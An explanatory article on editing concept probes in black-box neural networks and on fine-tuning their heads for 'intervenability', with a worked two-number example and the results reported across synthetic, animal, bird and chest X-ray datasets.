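# Fine-tuning neural networks so that edits made through concept probes change their predictions

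## What is a concept edit, and why can a network ignore it?

A concept edit changes a neural network's internal activations so that they represent a value a person has chosen for some human-understandable attribute of the input. Researchers call such an attribute a concept and usually give it a yes/no label. Examples are whether a bird has red wings and whether a lung contains fluid. A network that gets a concept wrong will often get its final answer wrong too, so a person who can see the correct value may want to fix the concept and have the network recompute its answer. In an ordinary network, however, the answer often doesn't change after the edit.

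Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, imagine a doctor using a chest X-ray classifier. In their experiments, the classifier predicts whether a radiograph shows any abnormal finding. The concepts are 13 other labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports, including edema (fluid in the lung), fracture and pneumonia. Suppose the classifier favors "no finding" but the doctor sees fluid. She could overrule it, and with this target she probably should, since fluid is itself a finding. With a harder target, such as the severity of a disease, she may not know how the concepts combine to give the answer, so it makes sense to correct the concept and let the network recompute its prediction.

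Finding the concept inside the network is difficult. Each layer of a network turns one list of numbers into another, and the lists between input and output are called hidden activations. If we cut the network after one of these layers, the part before the cut turns the image x into activations z, and the part after it, the head, turns z into a prediction. The X-ray classifier is a standard image network followed by four more layers, and the cut comes after the second of these four. The classifier is a black-box model, meaning that its developers trained it only to predict the target and reserved no layer for concepts, so no single number in z is labelled "fluid".

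One solution is to build the network differently. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, resize one layer to have one unit per concept, and add a training loss that pushes each unit towards its concept's true label. In the resulting concept bottleneck model (CBM), the head receives only the predicted concepts, so if a radiologist disagrees about a bone spur and overwrites that unit, the head recomputes the prediction from the new value. On knee X-rays graded for arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, correcting two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

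A CBM guarantees that an edit reaches the head, but not that the prediction improves. When Koh and colleagues gave the concept loss too little weight in training, supplying the true concepts made the predictions slightly worse. A CBM also needs concept labels throughout its training data. A hospital with a trained black-box model and a few thousand annotated images can't add the bottleneck without retraining, so it has to work with the model's existing activations.

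### The three steps of an edit

The tool for this is the concept probe, a small model trained to predict concepts from another network's hidden activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, introduced the linear version to study what each layer contains, though language researchers had trained similar classifiers on word vectors a year earlier. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that a linear probe locates a concept as a direction in activation space.

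A probe by itself only reports. Koh and colleagues objected in 2020 that even a good probe leaves it unclear how to alter the activations so as to change one concept alone. The procedure of Laguna and colleagues is an answer to that, and it has three steps:

1. Train a probe q to predict the concepts from z, using a small set of images with concept labels. The network itself stays fixed.
2. Take the concept values c′ that the user wants, and search for new activations z′ that satisfy the probe while staying close to the original z.
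3. Run the head on z′ and show the user the new prediction.

The second step is where the work happens. Ideally z′ would be the nearest point to z at which the probe reports exactly c′. In practice the procedure minimises a softer objective:

λ · L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

Here L is the concept loss, which grows as the probe's output gets further from the requested values, and d is the straight-line distance between the old and new activations. The search starts at z and takes small downhill steps until z′ almost stops changing.

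The number λ sets how much weight agreement with the probe gets relative to keeping the activations close to their original values. If λ is small, the activations barely move and the probe may still output the old value. Increasing it brings the probe's output closer to the new value but moves the activations further. Laguna and colleagues use 0.8 without tuning it, and find that larger values make edits more effective. But larger values can also give the head inputs unlike those it was trained on. The researchers plotted activations from synthetic data before and after editing, along the two main axes of variation. At λ = 0.2 the edited points mostly stayed among the originals, but at 0.4, half the default, many lay outside them.

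That objective includes neither the head nor the prediction. Step two searches for activations that change the probe's output, but nothing ensures that the same change will affect the head's output.

### Readable information and used information

A probe can read information that the network doesn't use. As Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, researchers train the probe after the network, without reference to the task the network performs. A high probe score therefore means that the activations contain information correlated with the concept, but not necessarily that any later layer uses it.

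Networks carry information they don't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one such network's sentence vectors with 82.8% accuracy, against 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When those vectors were random at the start, accuracy dropped to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. In an artificial task, the same researchers inserted a letter into strings at random, and a probe could detect it even though it was useless for the task.

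A second possibility is that the network used the concept earlier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes such information as left over from previous processing. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for leftover information in BERT, a language model that predicts words, by deleting what a probe could read. They trained a linear probe, removed the direction it had found, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. A probe could tell where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, yet word-prediction accuracy was 94.0% before that information was deleted and 94.2% after. Deleting fine-grained parts of speech, which a probe read only slightly better, cut it to 12%. Some of that damage came from the number of directions removed, since deleting as many random directions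 cut accuracy to 56%. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy did not predict how much deletion reduced word-prediction accuracy.

Image models show the same pattern. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, which keeps one vector for each image patch plus a summary vector, to count black shapes. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly from patches containing a shape, but replacing those patches' activations with ones from an image with a different count (an interchange intervention) could flip the answer. In the last layers, a probe could read the count from these patches with over 90% accuracy, but replacing their activations no longer changed the prediction, though replacing the summary vector did. The images are very simple, and Huang and Chang call their account of the mechanism preliminary. But *Refit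 the Probe* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in every pretrained model it covers, with the probe reading best several blocks after the point where deleting its direction does the most harm. This makes editing harder, because the natural choice of layer is the one where the probe scores highest.

Even within one layer, the probe and the head can rely on different features. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a truthfulness probe in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They broke the model's activations down into a large dictionary of features, then ranked the features by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by their effect on the model's output. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the output flipped the output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for features that mattered only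 to the probe.

### A network with two numbers

A network whose edited layer has only two activations, z = (a, b), is enough to show the problem. Both activations tend towards 1 when the concept is present and towards −1 when it is absent. The probe outputs a and ignores b. The head outputs sigmoid(3b), where the sigmoid function maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. As long as a and b rise and fall together, the probe and the head are both accurate, and we can't tell from their accuracy scores that they depend on different activations.

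For one input, the concept is present and the correct prediction is 1, but the network computes z = (−0.5, −0.5). The head returns sigmoid(3 × −0.5), or 0.18. A user then sets the concept to 1, which moves z to the nearest point where the probe outputs 1. That point is (1, −0.5), because changing b would add distance without affecting the probe's output. The head uses only b, so it still returns 0.18. If b had also moved to 1, the head would have returned 0.95.

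Increasing λ does not help, because it changes only a and leaves b at −0.5. If both terms of the objective are squared errors, the edited value of a is (λ − 0.5)/(λ + 1), which is 0.17 at λ = 0.8 and 0.85 at λ = 9, and approaches 1 as λ grows further.

The same geometry applies to larger layers. With a linear probe for one concept and straight-line distance, an edit moves the activations along the probe's weight vector, here (1, 0). If the head starts by taking a weighted sum of the activations, here with weights (0, 3), the edit changes that sum in proportion to the component of the head's weights along the probe's weight vector. When the two weight vectors are at right angles, as they are here, the sum doesn't change, however large the edit.

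Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, describe the same problem using a vector that holds two identical copies of a sentence's grammatical structure, one for the probe and one for the model. They looked for duplication in BERT by estimating how much information its activations contain about each word's depth in the grammatical tree. The first half of the activation vector held 2.2 nats (a unit of information), the second half 2.6, and the whole vector only 2.7, so most of this information is present in both halves. *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (2022) found such redundancy in all the networks it examined, which controlled simulated agents.

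Even without a second copy of the concept, a probe can miss the direction the network uses because of how its weights are fitted. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) starts from ordinary least squares, the textbook method for fitting a linear probe. Along each main axis of variation in the activations, this method sets the probe's weight to the activations' covariance with the concept divided by their variance. Where the variance is tiny, a chance correlation gets a very large weight. Ridge regression penalises large weights, which adds a constant to the divisor and reduces this effect. For people's birth years in the language model Llama-2-7B, the least-squares probe had a much lower reading error than the ridge probe (0.07 against 0.25), though this was measured on the data used to fit it. Edits along the least-squares direction left the error in the model's predicted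 decade at 13.7, the same as with no edit, while edits along the best ridge probe's direction reduced it to 7.1.

So the easiest fix to try is a better probe. Tucker and colleagues hid a random part of the activations from their probe at each training step, which forced it to spread its weight over every copy of the information. Edits through these probes clearly shifted the answers of a question-answering version of BERT, whereas edits through standard probes had small or noisy effects. But in two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, no edit through any probe they tried shifted the predicted probabilities by more than one percentage point. Those models gave the same answer to every test prompt, regardless of its grammar. A better probe can't help if the head doesn't use the concept in any form.

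Laguna and colleagues suspect something similar in their X-ray classifiers, where edits to the black box before any fine-tuning did not help. They add that a network can be right to ignore an edit, because a concept that carries no information about the target should have no effect. If the concept is informative and the head still ignores it, the network has to be changed, and there are two main ways to do this. One keeps the probe and the earlier layers fixed and retrains the head on edited activations until it responds to them correctly. In the two-number network, the head would have to learn to use a. The other, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) propose in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, chooses in advance which activations will represent the concept and trains the network to represent it there, so that users know which activations to replace when they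 edit it.

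## How does fine-tuning for intervenability work?

Before retraining a head to respond to edits, we need a way to measure how well it responds. Laguna and colleagues call their measure intervenability. It is the average fall in a network's prediction loss when somebody edits its concepts. As before, an edit changes the activations from z to z′. If g is the head and y is the correct answer, then:

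intervenability = average of [ ℓ(g(z), y) − ℓ(g(z′), y) ]

Here ℓ is the prediction loss, which grows as the prediction gets further from y. The average covers the inputs in a dataset and, for each input, the concept values c′ that a user might request. The probe-guided search turns each c′ into a z′. The result is positive if edits improve the predictions on average and negative if edits make them worse.

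For a classifier, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. A probability of 0.95 gives a loss of 0.05, and a probability of 0.18 gives a loss of 1.70. In the two-number network, the edit left the example's prediction at 0.18, so the loss is 1.70 before and after the edit, and this input contributes zero to the average. If the edit had also moved b, the activation that the head uses, the contribution would have been 1.70 − 0.05 = 1.65.

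The same definition works for a concept bottleneck model, except that the head takes the concepts as input, so c′ replaces z′. The definition generalises the test used by Koh and colleagues, who set a random group of concepts to their true values and measured how far the error fell. It also resembles model reliance, an older statistic that divides a model's loss after one of its inputs is scrambled by its loss before. If the edit replaces one concept with noise, intervenability gives the corresponding difference instead of a ratio, and a strongly negative value means that the head relies on that concept.

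Cross-entropy can't fall below zero, so no input can add more to the intervenability score than its loss before editing. A model that makes many mistakes therefore has more room for a high score than an accurate one, and comparing two models' intervenability would be misleading without also comparing their losses before editing.

### Choosing the edits

The result depends on which edits go into the average. Laguna and colleagues write π for the distribution of edited values c′. This distribution can depend on the input, its true concepts, the probe's output, the network's prediction and the correct answer. In a study with real users, the users' edits would replace samples from π.

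The simplest choice is the random-subset strategy, which picks k concepts uniformly at random and sets them to their true labels. The other concepts keep the values the probe predicted, so the search tries to hold them there while it moves the chosen ones.

Koh and colleagues asked in 2020 whether edits would be more effective if the user corrected the most informative concepts for each example. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried several ways of choosing these concepts. One is to score each concept by how uncertain the model is about it and correct the highest-scoring concepts first. The score is 1/|ĉ − 0.5|, where ĉ is the predicted probability that the concept is present, so a concept at 0.55 scores 20 and a concept at 0.95 scores about 2.2. Laguna and colleagues instead draw concepts at random in proportion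 to these scores, so the concept at 0.55 is nine times as likely to be drawn first as the one at 0.95.

The strategy for choosing which concepts to correct can matter a lot. In a bottleneck model that classifies birds, Shin and colleagues had to correct 43 randomly chosen concepts to halve the error, but only 12 when they chose by uncertainty. The gap was smaller when they corrected whole groups of related concepts at a time. They then needed 11 of 28 groups when choosing at random and 7 when choosing by uncertainty. Laguna and colleagues also found that choosing by uncertainty helped on photographs of animals, but it made no difference on their synthetic data. They had generated those data so that every concept was, on average, equally hard to predict and equally useful, which leaves little to gain from choosing some concepts before others. An intervenability score therefore depends on the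 network, the probe and the strategy.

### When a low score is not a fault

Intervenability should be about zero for a concept that carries no information about the answer. It should also be about zero for a useful concept that the network already predicts almost perfectly. Suppose the two-number network computes z = (1, 1) for an input where the concept is present. The probe already outputs 1, so the edit changes nothing and the input contributes zero to the score. If most inputs are like this, even a head that responds perfectly to edits will get a low score.

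A low intervenability score may also be due to the probe. Laguna and colleagues point out that edits are meaningful only if the activations correlate with the concepts and the probe can predict the concepts accurately. Otherwise the edited activations are likely to be spurious and may make the network's predictions worse. So a low score alone doesn't justify retraining the head. Retraining is justified if the true concepts help to predict the answer, the probe predicts them reasonably well but makes some mistakes, and correcting those mistakes still doesn't improve the network's predictions.

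### From the measure to a training loss

Intervenability is differentiable, so gradient descent can increase it directly. But it measures how much an edit reduces the loss, and that reduction also grows when the unedited prediction gets worse. If the head in the example returned 0.01 before the edit instead of 0.18, its unedited loss would be 4.61. An edit that brought the prediction to 0.95 would then contribute 4.56 instead of 1.65, even though the edited prediction would be the same. For this reason, Laguna and colleagues warn that naively maximising intervenability may reduce predictive performance.

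They therefore combine it with the ordinary prediction loss. Training minimises the ordinary loss minus intervenability, which for one input and one edit is:

ℓ(g(z), y) − [ ℓ(g(z), y) − ℓ(g(z′), y) ] = ℓ(g(z′), y)

The loss on the unedited activations appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, leaving only the loss on the edited activations. Adding the ordinary loss therefore removes the incentive to make unedited predictions worse, but because the cancellation is exact, there is also no incentive to keep them good.

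A more general version multiplies intervenability by a weight β, greater than 0 and at most 1:

ℓ(g(z), y) − β · [ ℓ(g(z), y) − ℓ(g(z′), y) ] = (1 − β) · ℓ(g(z), y) + β · ℓ(g(z′), y)

At β = 0.5, edited and unedited predictions count equally. At β = 1 the unedited term disappears and we are back at the loss on edited activations alone. (Above 1, the unedited term would have a negative weight, and training would again benefit from making those predictions worse.)

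Laguna and colleagues use β = 1 in all their experiments. The January 2024 version of their paper starts from the weighted formula. To simplify the computation, they then set β to 1, which removes the unedited term. The NeurIPS version describes the same method but starts from the simple case and gives the weighted formula as a generalisation, so it is harder to see why the term is missing.

### The algorithm, step by step

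The procedure needs a trained network and a set of inputs with both concept labels and correct answers. Laguna and colleagues use their validation set, which they had held back when training the network. At β = 1 the steps are:

1. Train the probe q on the labelled set. After this, neither the probe nor the layers before the cut change again.
2. Shuffle the labelled set and split it into small batches. Steps 3 to 7 run on each batch in turn, and one full pass through the set is an epoch.
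3. Compute the activations z, the head's prediction g(z) and the probe's concept predictions ĉ = q(z).
4. Draw the requested values c′ from π. With the random-subset strategy, this means copying ĉ and overwriting some of its entries with the true labels.
5. Run the probe-guided search for the z′ that minimises λ · L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′), until it settles or reaches a limit on the number of updates.
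6. Run the head on the edited activations to get g(z′).
7. Adjust the head's weights slightly in the direction that reduces ℓ(g(z′), y).

After a fixed number of epochs, the result is the original network with a new set of weights in its head.

This is formally a nested problem, with a search for the best z′ inside a search for the best head, but the inner search doesn't depend on the head. The expression in step 5 contains the original activations, the probe, the requested concepts and λ, and none of the head's weights. For a given input and c′, the search therefore ends at the same z′ whether the head is original, tuned or random. In most nested problems, changing the outer variables changes the inner solution, and the training step has to account for that. This one avoids that difficulty because z′ stays fixed as the head changes.

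Step 7 is ordinary supervised learning, in which the head learns to predict the true answers from the edited activations. We could compute these activations in advance and train the head on them with standard software. Laguna and colleagues compute them during training instead, so that each pass through the data can use a new random choice of concepts.

This relies on π not using the head. The random strategy uses no information about the model, and the uncertainty-based strategy uses only the probe's output, so both meet that condition. Shin and colleagues also tested a strategy that corrects the concept expected to change the prediction most. If π worked that way, the choice of edits would depend on the current head, so saved edits would go out of date as the head changed. It would also be slower, because with k concepts the strategy takes 2k + 2 passes through the head for each prediction,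 or 28 for the 13 concepts in the chest X-ray data.

Laguna and colleagues keep λ at 0.8, use a linear probe and edit a random half of the concepts in every example. They train the probe for 150 epochs and then the head for 150, or for 20 epochs each on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. All training uses batches of 64. They describe the linear probe and random choice of concepts as a proof of concept, and do not search exhaustively for better settings.

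The method uses a modest amount of labelled data. One of the two chest X-ray datasets has 54,276 images, and the probe and the new head are both trained on its validation set, which is a tenth of that, or about 5,400 images. When the early layers come from a pretrained model such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, fine-tuning takes between 10 minutes and an hour. Training one of the X-ray classifiers from scratch takes up to 10 hours on the same graphics cards.

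### Why β stays at 1

When β is below 1 in the general formula, training also updates the layers before the cut, because both loss terms depend on their output z. The unedited loss uses z directly, and the edited loss depends on it through a search that starts at z and penalises distance from it. But the probe was trained on the old activations, so it may be inaccurate on the new ones.

Suppose training doubled both activations in the two-number network. An input with the concept present would now typically have a = 2, but the old probe would still associate "present" with a = 1, so an edit would move a only half as far as it should. If training reversed the sign of a, the edit would move it in the wrong direction. To prevent this, we would have to refit the probe each time the early layers changed. This adds a third problem inside the other two. We would fit the probe, use it to find z′,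 then use z′ to update the network. For simplicity, Laguna and colleagues write the general formula with a fixed probe, but they say that it should ideally be refitted at the innermost level.

Setting β to 1 and freezing the early layers avoids all of this. It also keeps the activations unchanged, so any other models that use them for other tasks continue to work. The probe's output for an unedited input is exactly the same before and after fine-tuning, so any new response to edits must come from the head.

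Freezing the early layers doesn't require β = 1, however. With β set to 0.5, the head could be trained on edited and unedited activations together. The probe would stay valid because z would not change. This would add little computation, since step 3 already computes the unedited prediction g(z), which the random-subset strategy never uses. Training would then directly penalize the head's errors on unedited activations, but it might also weaken the head's response to edits.

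Keeping both terms is easier when a concept model is trained from scratch, because the concept predictor is trained with the rest of the model and there is no separate probe to refit. *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) introduced models that represent each concept with two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". It also introduced RandInt, a training method that sets each concept to its true value with a fixed probability, independently of the others. The number of corrected concepts therefore varies between examples, whereas Laguna and colleagues always correct half.

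Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, argue that most concept bottleneck models have no incentive to respond well to edits, since they meet none during training. They find RandInt insufficient because it penalises a wrong answer equally after one correction and after many. Their own loss compares predictions before and after a sequence of T corrections:

[ ℓ(before) + γ^T · ℓ(after) ] / (1 + γ^T)

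The constant γ is at least 1, so mistakes after a longer sequence of corrections are penalized more. In the weighted formula, β equals γ^T / (1 + γ^T), which is 0.5 if γ = 1 and about 0.72 after ten corrections if γ = 1.1. Because β never reaches 1, the earlier prediction always has some weight, although that prediction may already include a few random corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also train the model to choose which concept the user should correct next. During training, it imitates a strategy that is given the right answer and always picks the correction that most increases that answer's probability. Laguna and colleagues keep π, their strategy for choosing concepts, fixed and suggest learning it alongside the head as a possible improvement.

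### The two-number network after tuning

Before fine-tuning, the head of the two-number network has a weight of 0 on a and 3 on b. After an exact edit, the example input has activations (1, −0.5). With cross-entropy and a sigmoid, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error times the activation. The error is 1 − 0.18 = 0.82, so the weight on a increases in proportion to 0.82 and the weight on b decreases in proportion to 0.41.

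This continues over many inputs because exact edits always make a agree with the true concept, while b still contains the network's original mistakes. Suppose training stops when the head is sigmoid(3a + b). The table compares the two heads on four sets of activations, for inputs where the concept is present and the correct answer is 1.

| Activations (a, b) | Original head, sigmoid(3b) | Tuned head, sigmoid(3a + b) |
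|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, −0.5), the example before the edit | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| (1, −0.5), the example after the edit | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| (1, 1), both activations right | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| (−0.5, 1), only b right | 0.95 | 0.38 |

The edit now works, raising the prediction from 0.12 to 0.92. But the unedited prediction has worsened, falling from 0.18 to 0.12. Both activations are wrong for this input, and the total weight on them has risen from 3 to 4, which pushes the prediction further toward the wrong answer. The same increase improves the prediction when both activations are right.

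The example's contribution to intervenability rises from 0 to 2.05, with 1.62 coming from the better prediction after the edit and 0.43 from the worse prediction before it. Damage to unedited predictions no longer lowers the training loss, but it still raises intervenability, so anyone reporting a rise in intervenability also needs to report the unedited loss.

In the last row the damage is more serious. The original head used b and was right, but the tuned head relies mainly on a and gives the wrong answer. If the network instead computes (1, −0.5) with no edit, the original head is wrong and the tuned head is right. Whether fine-tuning raises or lowers accuracy without edits therefore depends on which of the two activations is more often correct. The training loss doesn't measure that, because its edits have already corrected a.

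These numbers assume an edit that moves a to 1. The softer search moves a only to 0.17 at λ = 0.8, and the tuned head then returns 0.50. At λ = 9, a reaches 0.85 and the head returns 0.89. Once the head uses a, the size of each edit affects its prediction. A head trained with λ = 0.8 would receive smaller changes in a and would need a larger weight on it to give the same response, so it makes sense to use the same λ for training and for the user's edits.

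### What the training loss leaves out

During fine-tuning, every edit replaces a predicted concept with its true value, and the label is always the true answer for that input. But users may also set concepts to values that are false for the input. Laguna and colleagues give the example of a user who edits the concepts of a correctly classified grizzly bear until the network predicts a polar bear. A doctor might ask how the prediction would change if there were fluid in the lung, or might enter the wrong finding by mistake. The training loss doesn't cover these cases. Covering them would require the right answer for combinations of concepts that the image doesn't show, which an ordinary labelled dataset doesn't provide.

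The head also trains only on edits of one size. In the synthetic data, each training edit corrects 15 of the 30 concepts. Correcting a single concept produces a kind of activation that was absent from training, so the head's response depends on how well it generalises. RandInt varies the number of corrections, but because it chooses whether to correct each concept independently, very small edits are rare when there are many concepts, unless the probability of correcting each one is low.

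The loss also does not directly protect accuracy without edits, but training protects it somewhat when z′ stays close to z, because the head then trains on nearly unedited activations. This happens when the probe already predicts the right concepts with confidence, since the search has little to correct. A smaller λ keeps z′ closer to z for all inputs, and as λ approaches zero the method becomes ordinary fine-tuning of the head. The protection is weakest where the probe is wrong, because those activations move furthest.

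One experiment suggests that training without a loss term for unedited predictions needn't be harmful. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a small module to a trained bottleneck model that estimates how its concepts vary together, so that correcting one also updates the others. In one version, they train this module only on edited examples. They correct a fixed number of random concepts several times per example and average the losses to make training more stable. On bird photographs, accuracy without edits was 68.2%, compared with 68.4% when they trained the module without any edits. But training on edits took 19 times as long, and they tested only one dataset. More importantly, they kept the head frozen, so their training could damage unedited predictions much less than a method that changes every weight in the head.

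Because fine-tuning doesn't change the early layers, a developer could also keep a copy of the original head and use the tuned one only after an edit. Predictions without edits would then be exactly as accurate as before. But any edit could make the prediction jump, even one that only confirmed the probe's output. In the two-number network, switching heads would change the prediction for an input with z = (−0.5, 1) from 0.95 to 0.38 without any change to z.

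## Does fine-tuning for intervenability make edits work, and what happens to accuracy without them?

Laguna and colleagues tested fine-tuning for intervenability on seven datasets, running each experiment with ten random seeds. The tuned networks responded to edits on all seven, including two sets of chest X-rays where edits had no effect before fine-tuning. Without edits, their predictions improved on the X-rays, barely changed on animal photographs and got worse on bird photographs. It is less clear how much of this comes from training on edits, because the tuned heads also learned from labelled images that the original networks had never trained on.

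### The datasets and the rival methods

The synthetic data have 50,000 examples, each with 1,500 input numbers, 30 concepts and a yes/no target. In the complete version, the target depends only on those 30 concepts. In the incomplete version, it depends on 120 attributes, and the models get labels for only 30 of them.

Two datasets consist of photographs with human-made concept labels. Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) has 37,322 pictures of 50 species and 85 concepts, such as "fierce" and "walks". CUB has 11,788 pictures of 200 bird species and 112 concepts. In both, every picture of a species has the same labels, so a picture of a grizzly bear sitting down still has the label "walks".

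The language model GPT-3 generated the concepts for CIFAR-10 (60,000 small pictures of ten kinds of object) and ImageNet. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, then labeled which pictures had which concept. The last two datasets contain chest X-rays. MIMIC-CXR has the 54,276 already mentioned, from a Boston hospital, and CheXpert has 49,408 from Stanford. Their concept labels differ from image to image.

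Laguna and colleagues compared the tuned network with six others:

- The untuned black box minimises the prediction loss alone. Users edit it with the same probe-guided search.
- The CBM minimises the prediction loss plus the concept loss, with equal weights.
- The post hoc CBM keeps the black box's early layers and fits a probe to predict the concepts. It then fits a new head that minimises the prediction loss using only the probe's outputs, and an edit overwrites those outputs.
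- A variant of the post hoc CBM adds a residual path, which is a linear model that reads the activations directly and corrects the head's prediction.
- Multitask fine-tuning minimises the prediction loss plus the probe's concept loss, and updates the early layers, the probe and the head together.
- The appended-concepts network minimises the prediction loss with a head that receives the activations and the concept labels side by side. Training replaces each label with 0.5 half the time, and at test time every concept that the user hasn't supplied is set to 0.5.

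The last four train on the same held-out validation set as the tuned network. There is no CBM for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet because the early layers come from Stable Diffusion and retraining them would have taken too much compute.

### The response to edits

Laguna and colleagues tested each model by correcting larger and larger groups of concepts and plotting how well it then predicted the target. Their main measure is AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

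On the complete synthetic data, edits improved the black box even before tuning, but they improved the CBM much more, as one would expect when the target was built to depend only on the concepts. Tuning brought the black box roughly level with the CBM. The January 2024 version of the study by Laguna and colleagues includes a third synthetic dataset, in which a hidden common cause produces both the inputs and the concepts. Tuning helped there too, but they describe the result as comparable to the CBM's only on the other two synthetic datasets.

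The case for the method is stronger on the incomplete synthetic data. A CBM does worse than a black box here because its head receives only 30 of the 120 attributes, while the black box can use anything its activations carry. After tuning, the black box responded more strongly to edits and still outperformed the CBM. This setting is probably more realistic, since a hand-written list of concepts will rarely cover everything a network can use.

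Edits made the post hoc CBM worse on the incomplete data. Laguna and colleagues suspect leakage, which happens when a predicted concept carries extra information about the target. If the probe outputs 0.7 for a concept, the exact value may contain information the head uses beyond whether the concept is present. Replacing it with 1 corrects the concept but removes that extra information. The residual path raised average performance slightly but did not make edits more effective.

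On AwA2, edits already helped the black box before tuning, and the tuned version overtook the CBM. On CUB, the CBM did very well, as expected when concepts and species are so closely tied, and tuning made edits to the black box considerably more effective. The tuned network also responded better to edits than the other models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the method can work without human concept labels.

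Fine-tuning made the largest difference on the chest X-rays. Before tuning, correcting concepts did not improve the black box's predictions on either dataset. After tuning, it clearly did, and the tuned network also did better than the CBM. Edits to the post hoc CBMs helped slightly, had no effect or did harm, with or without the residual path.

Multitask fine-tuning shows that a better probe doesn't guarantee more effective edits. On the complete synthetic data, it raised the probe's average AUROC from 0.716 to 0.784, but the network gained less from corrections than the untuned black box did. The multitask loss rewards activations that encode the concepts, but it doesn't encourage the head to use them. The appended-concepts network also did poorly. This is more surprising because its head receives the true concepts directly.

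In several datasets, the true concepts almost determine the target. Most of the 13 X-ray concepts are themselves findings, so correcting all of them nearly gives the head the answer. In AwA2 and CUB, the full list of concepts can identify the species. A high score after many corrections on these curves shows that the head has learned to use the concepts, but it is little evidence of whether editing would help a doctor. The first few corrections are a fairer test, and so are the incomplete synthetic data, where even 30 correct concepts leave much of the target undetermined.

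### How much the settings matter

The method needs few labels, at least on simple data. Laguna and colleagues cut the validation set for the complete synthetic data from 10,000 examples to 50, and edits to the tuned network still had a clear effect. Post hoc CBMs, and ordinary CBMs trained on the same few examples, were hurt much more by the reduction. This is surprising because a linear probe on the edited layer's 256 activations can fit almost any labelling of 50 examples, including chance patterns. But each concept is present in half of the synthetic examples, whereas a sample of 50 X-rays might not include some of the rarer findings.

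They also varied the settings of the edit, mostly on untuned black boxes. They tried five values of λ, from 0.2 to 3.2, on the synthetic data and AwA2. Edits helped at every value on AwA2, and larger values helped more on both datasets, partly because the edits always used the true concepts. If a user enters a wrong concept value, a larger λ will enforce the mistake more strongly.

A nonlinear probe, with one hidden layer, made edits more effective than a linear one on both datasets. All the main results use linear probes, so the procedure may be more effective than they suggest.

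The uncertainty-based strategy, which helped on AwA2 but not on the synthetic data, ignores whether a concept affects the prediction. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which builds synthetic tests for CBMs, uses a score that takes this into account:

q · (1 − q) · |change in the prediction| / cost

Here q is the predicted probability of the concept, the change is the difference in the prediction between setting the concept to 1 and setting it to 0, and the cost is the cost of checking the concept. Suppose two concepts cost the same to check. One has q = 0.55 and can move the prediction by 0.02, so it scores 0.005. The other has q = 0.95 and can move the prediction by 0.6, so it scores 0.029 and comes first, although the model is much less uncertain about it. This procedure would stop immediately on a network that ignores edits, because no concept changes the prediction.

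The choice of distance matters more. Laguna and colleagues replaced straight-line distance with cosine distance, which compares only the directions of the two activation vectors. Edits to untuned networks then became visibly less effective on the synthetic data and slightly harmful on AwA2, but networks tuned with cosine distance responded as well as those tuned with straight-line distance. An untuned network may therefore seem to respond to a concept under one kind of edit but not another, while a tuned head learns to respond to the kind used in its training.

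### Predictions without edits

The next table gives each model's AUROC without edits. The synthetic row uses the complete version, and the CheXpert row comes from the January 2024 version of the study.

| Dataset | Black box | CBM | Post hoc CBM | Multitask | Appended concepts | Tuned for intervenability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.686 | 0.713 | 0.707 | 0.687 | 0.682 | 0.695 |
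| AwA2 | 0.996 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.879 | – | 0.888 | 0.870 | 0.876 | 0.873 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.789 | 0.765 | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.773 | 0.808 |
| CheXpert | 0.785 | 0.786 | 0.819 | 0.768 | 0.749 | 0.819 |

On the X-rays, tuning raised AUROC from 0.789 to 0.808 and from 0.785 to 0.819. Both gains are well above the standard deviation across the ten runs, which was about 0.01 or less. On the synthetic data, the gain of 0.009 is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.05. AwA2 stayed at 0.996, but this is weak evidence that tuning is harmless, because the task was already almost solved. The fall on CIFAR-10, from 0.879 to 0.873, is small but probably real, since it is twice the tuned network's standard deviation.

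The clearest harm is on CUB, where Laguna and colleagues report that the tuned network's performance without edits was "visibly lower" than the untuned black box's. They attribute this to a poor association between the concepts and the black box's learned activations. This fits the earlier point that training protects unedited predictions least where the probe is often wrong.

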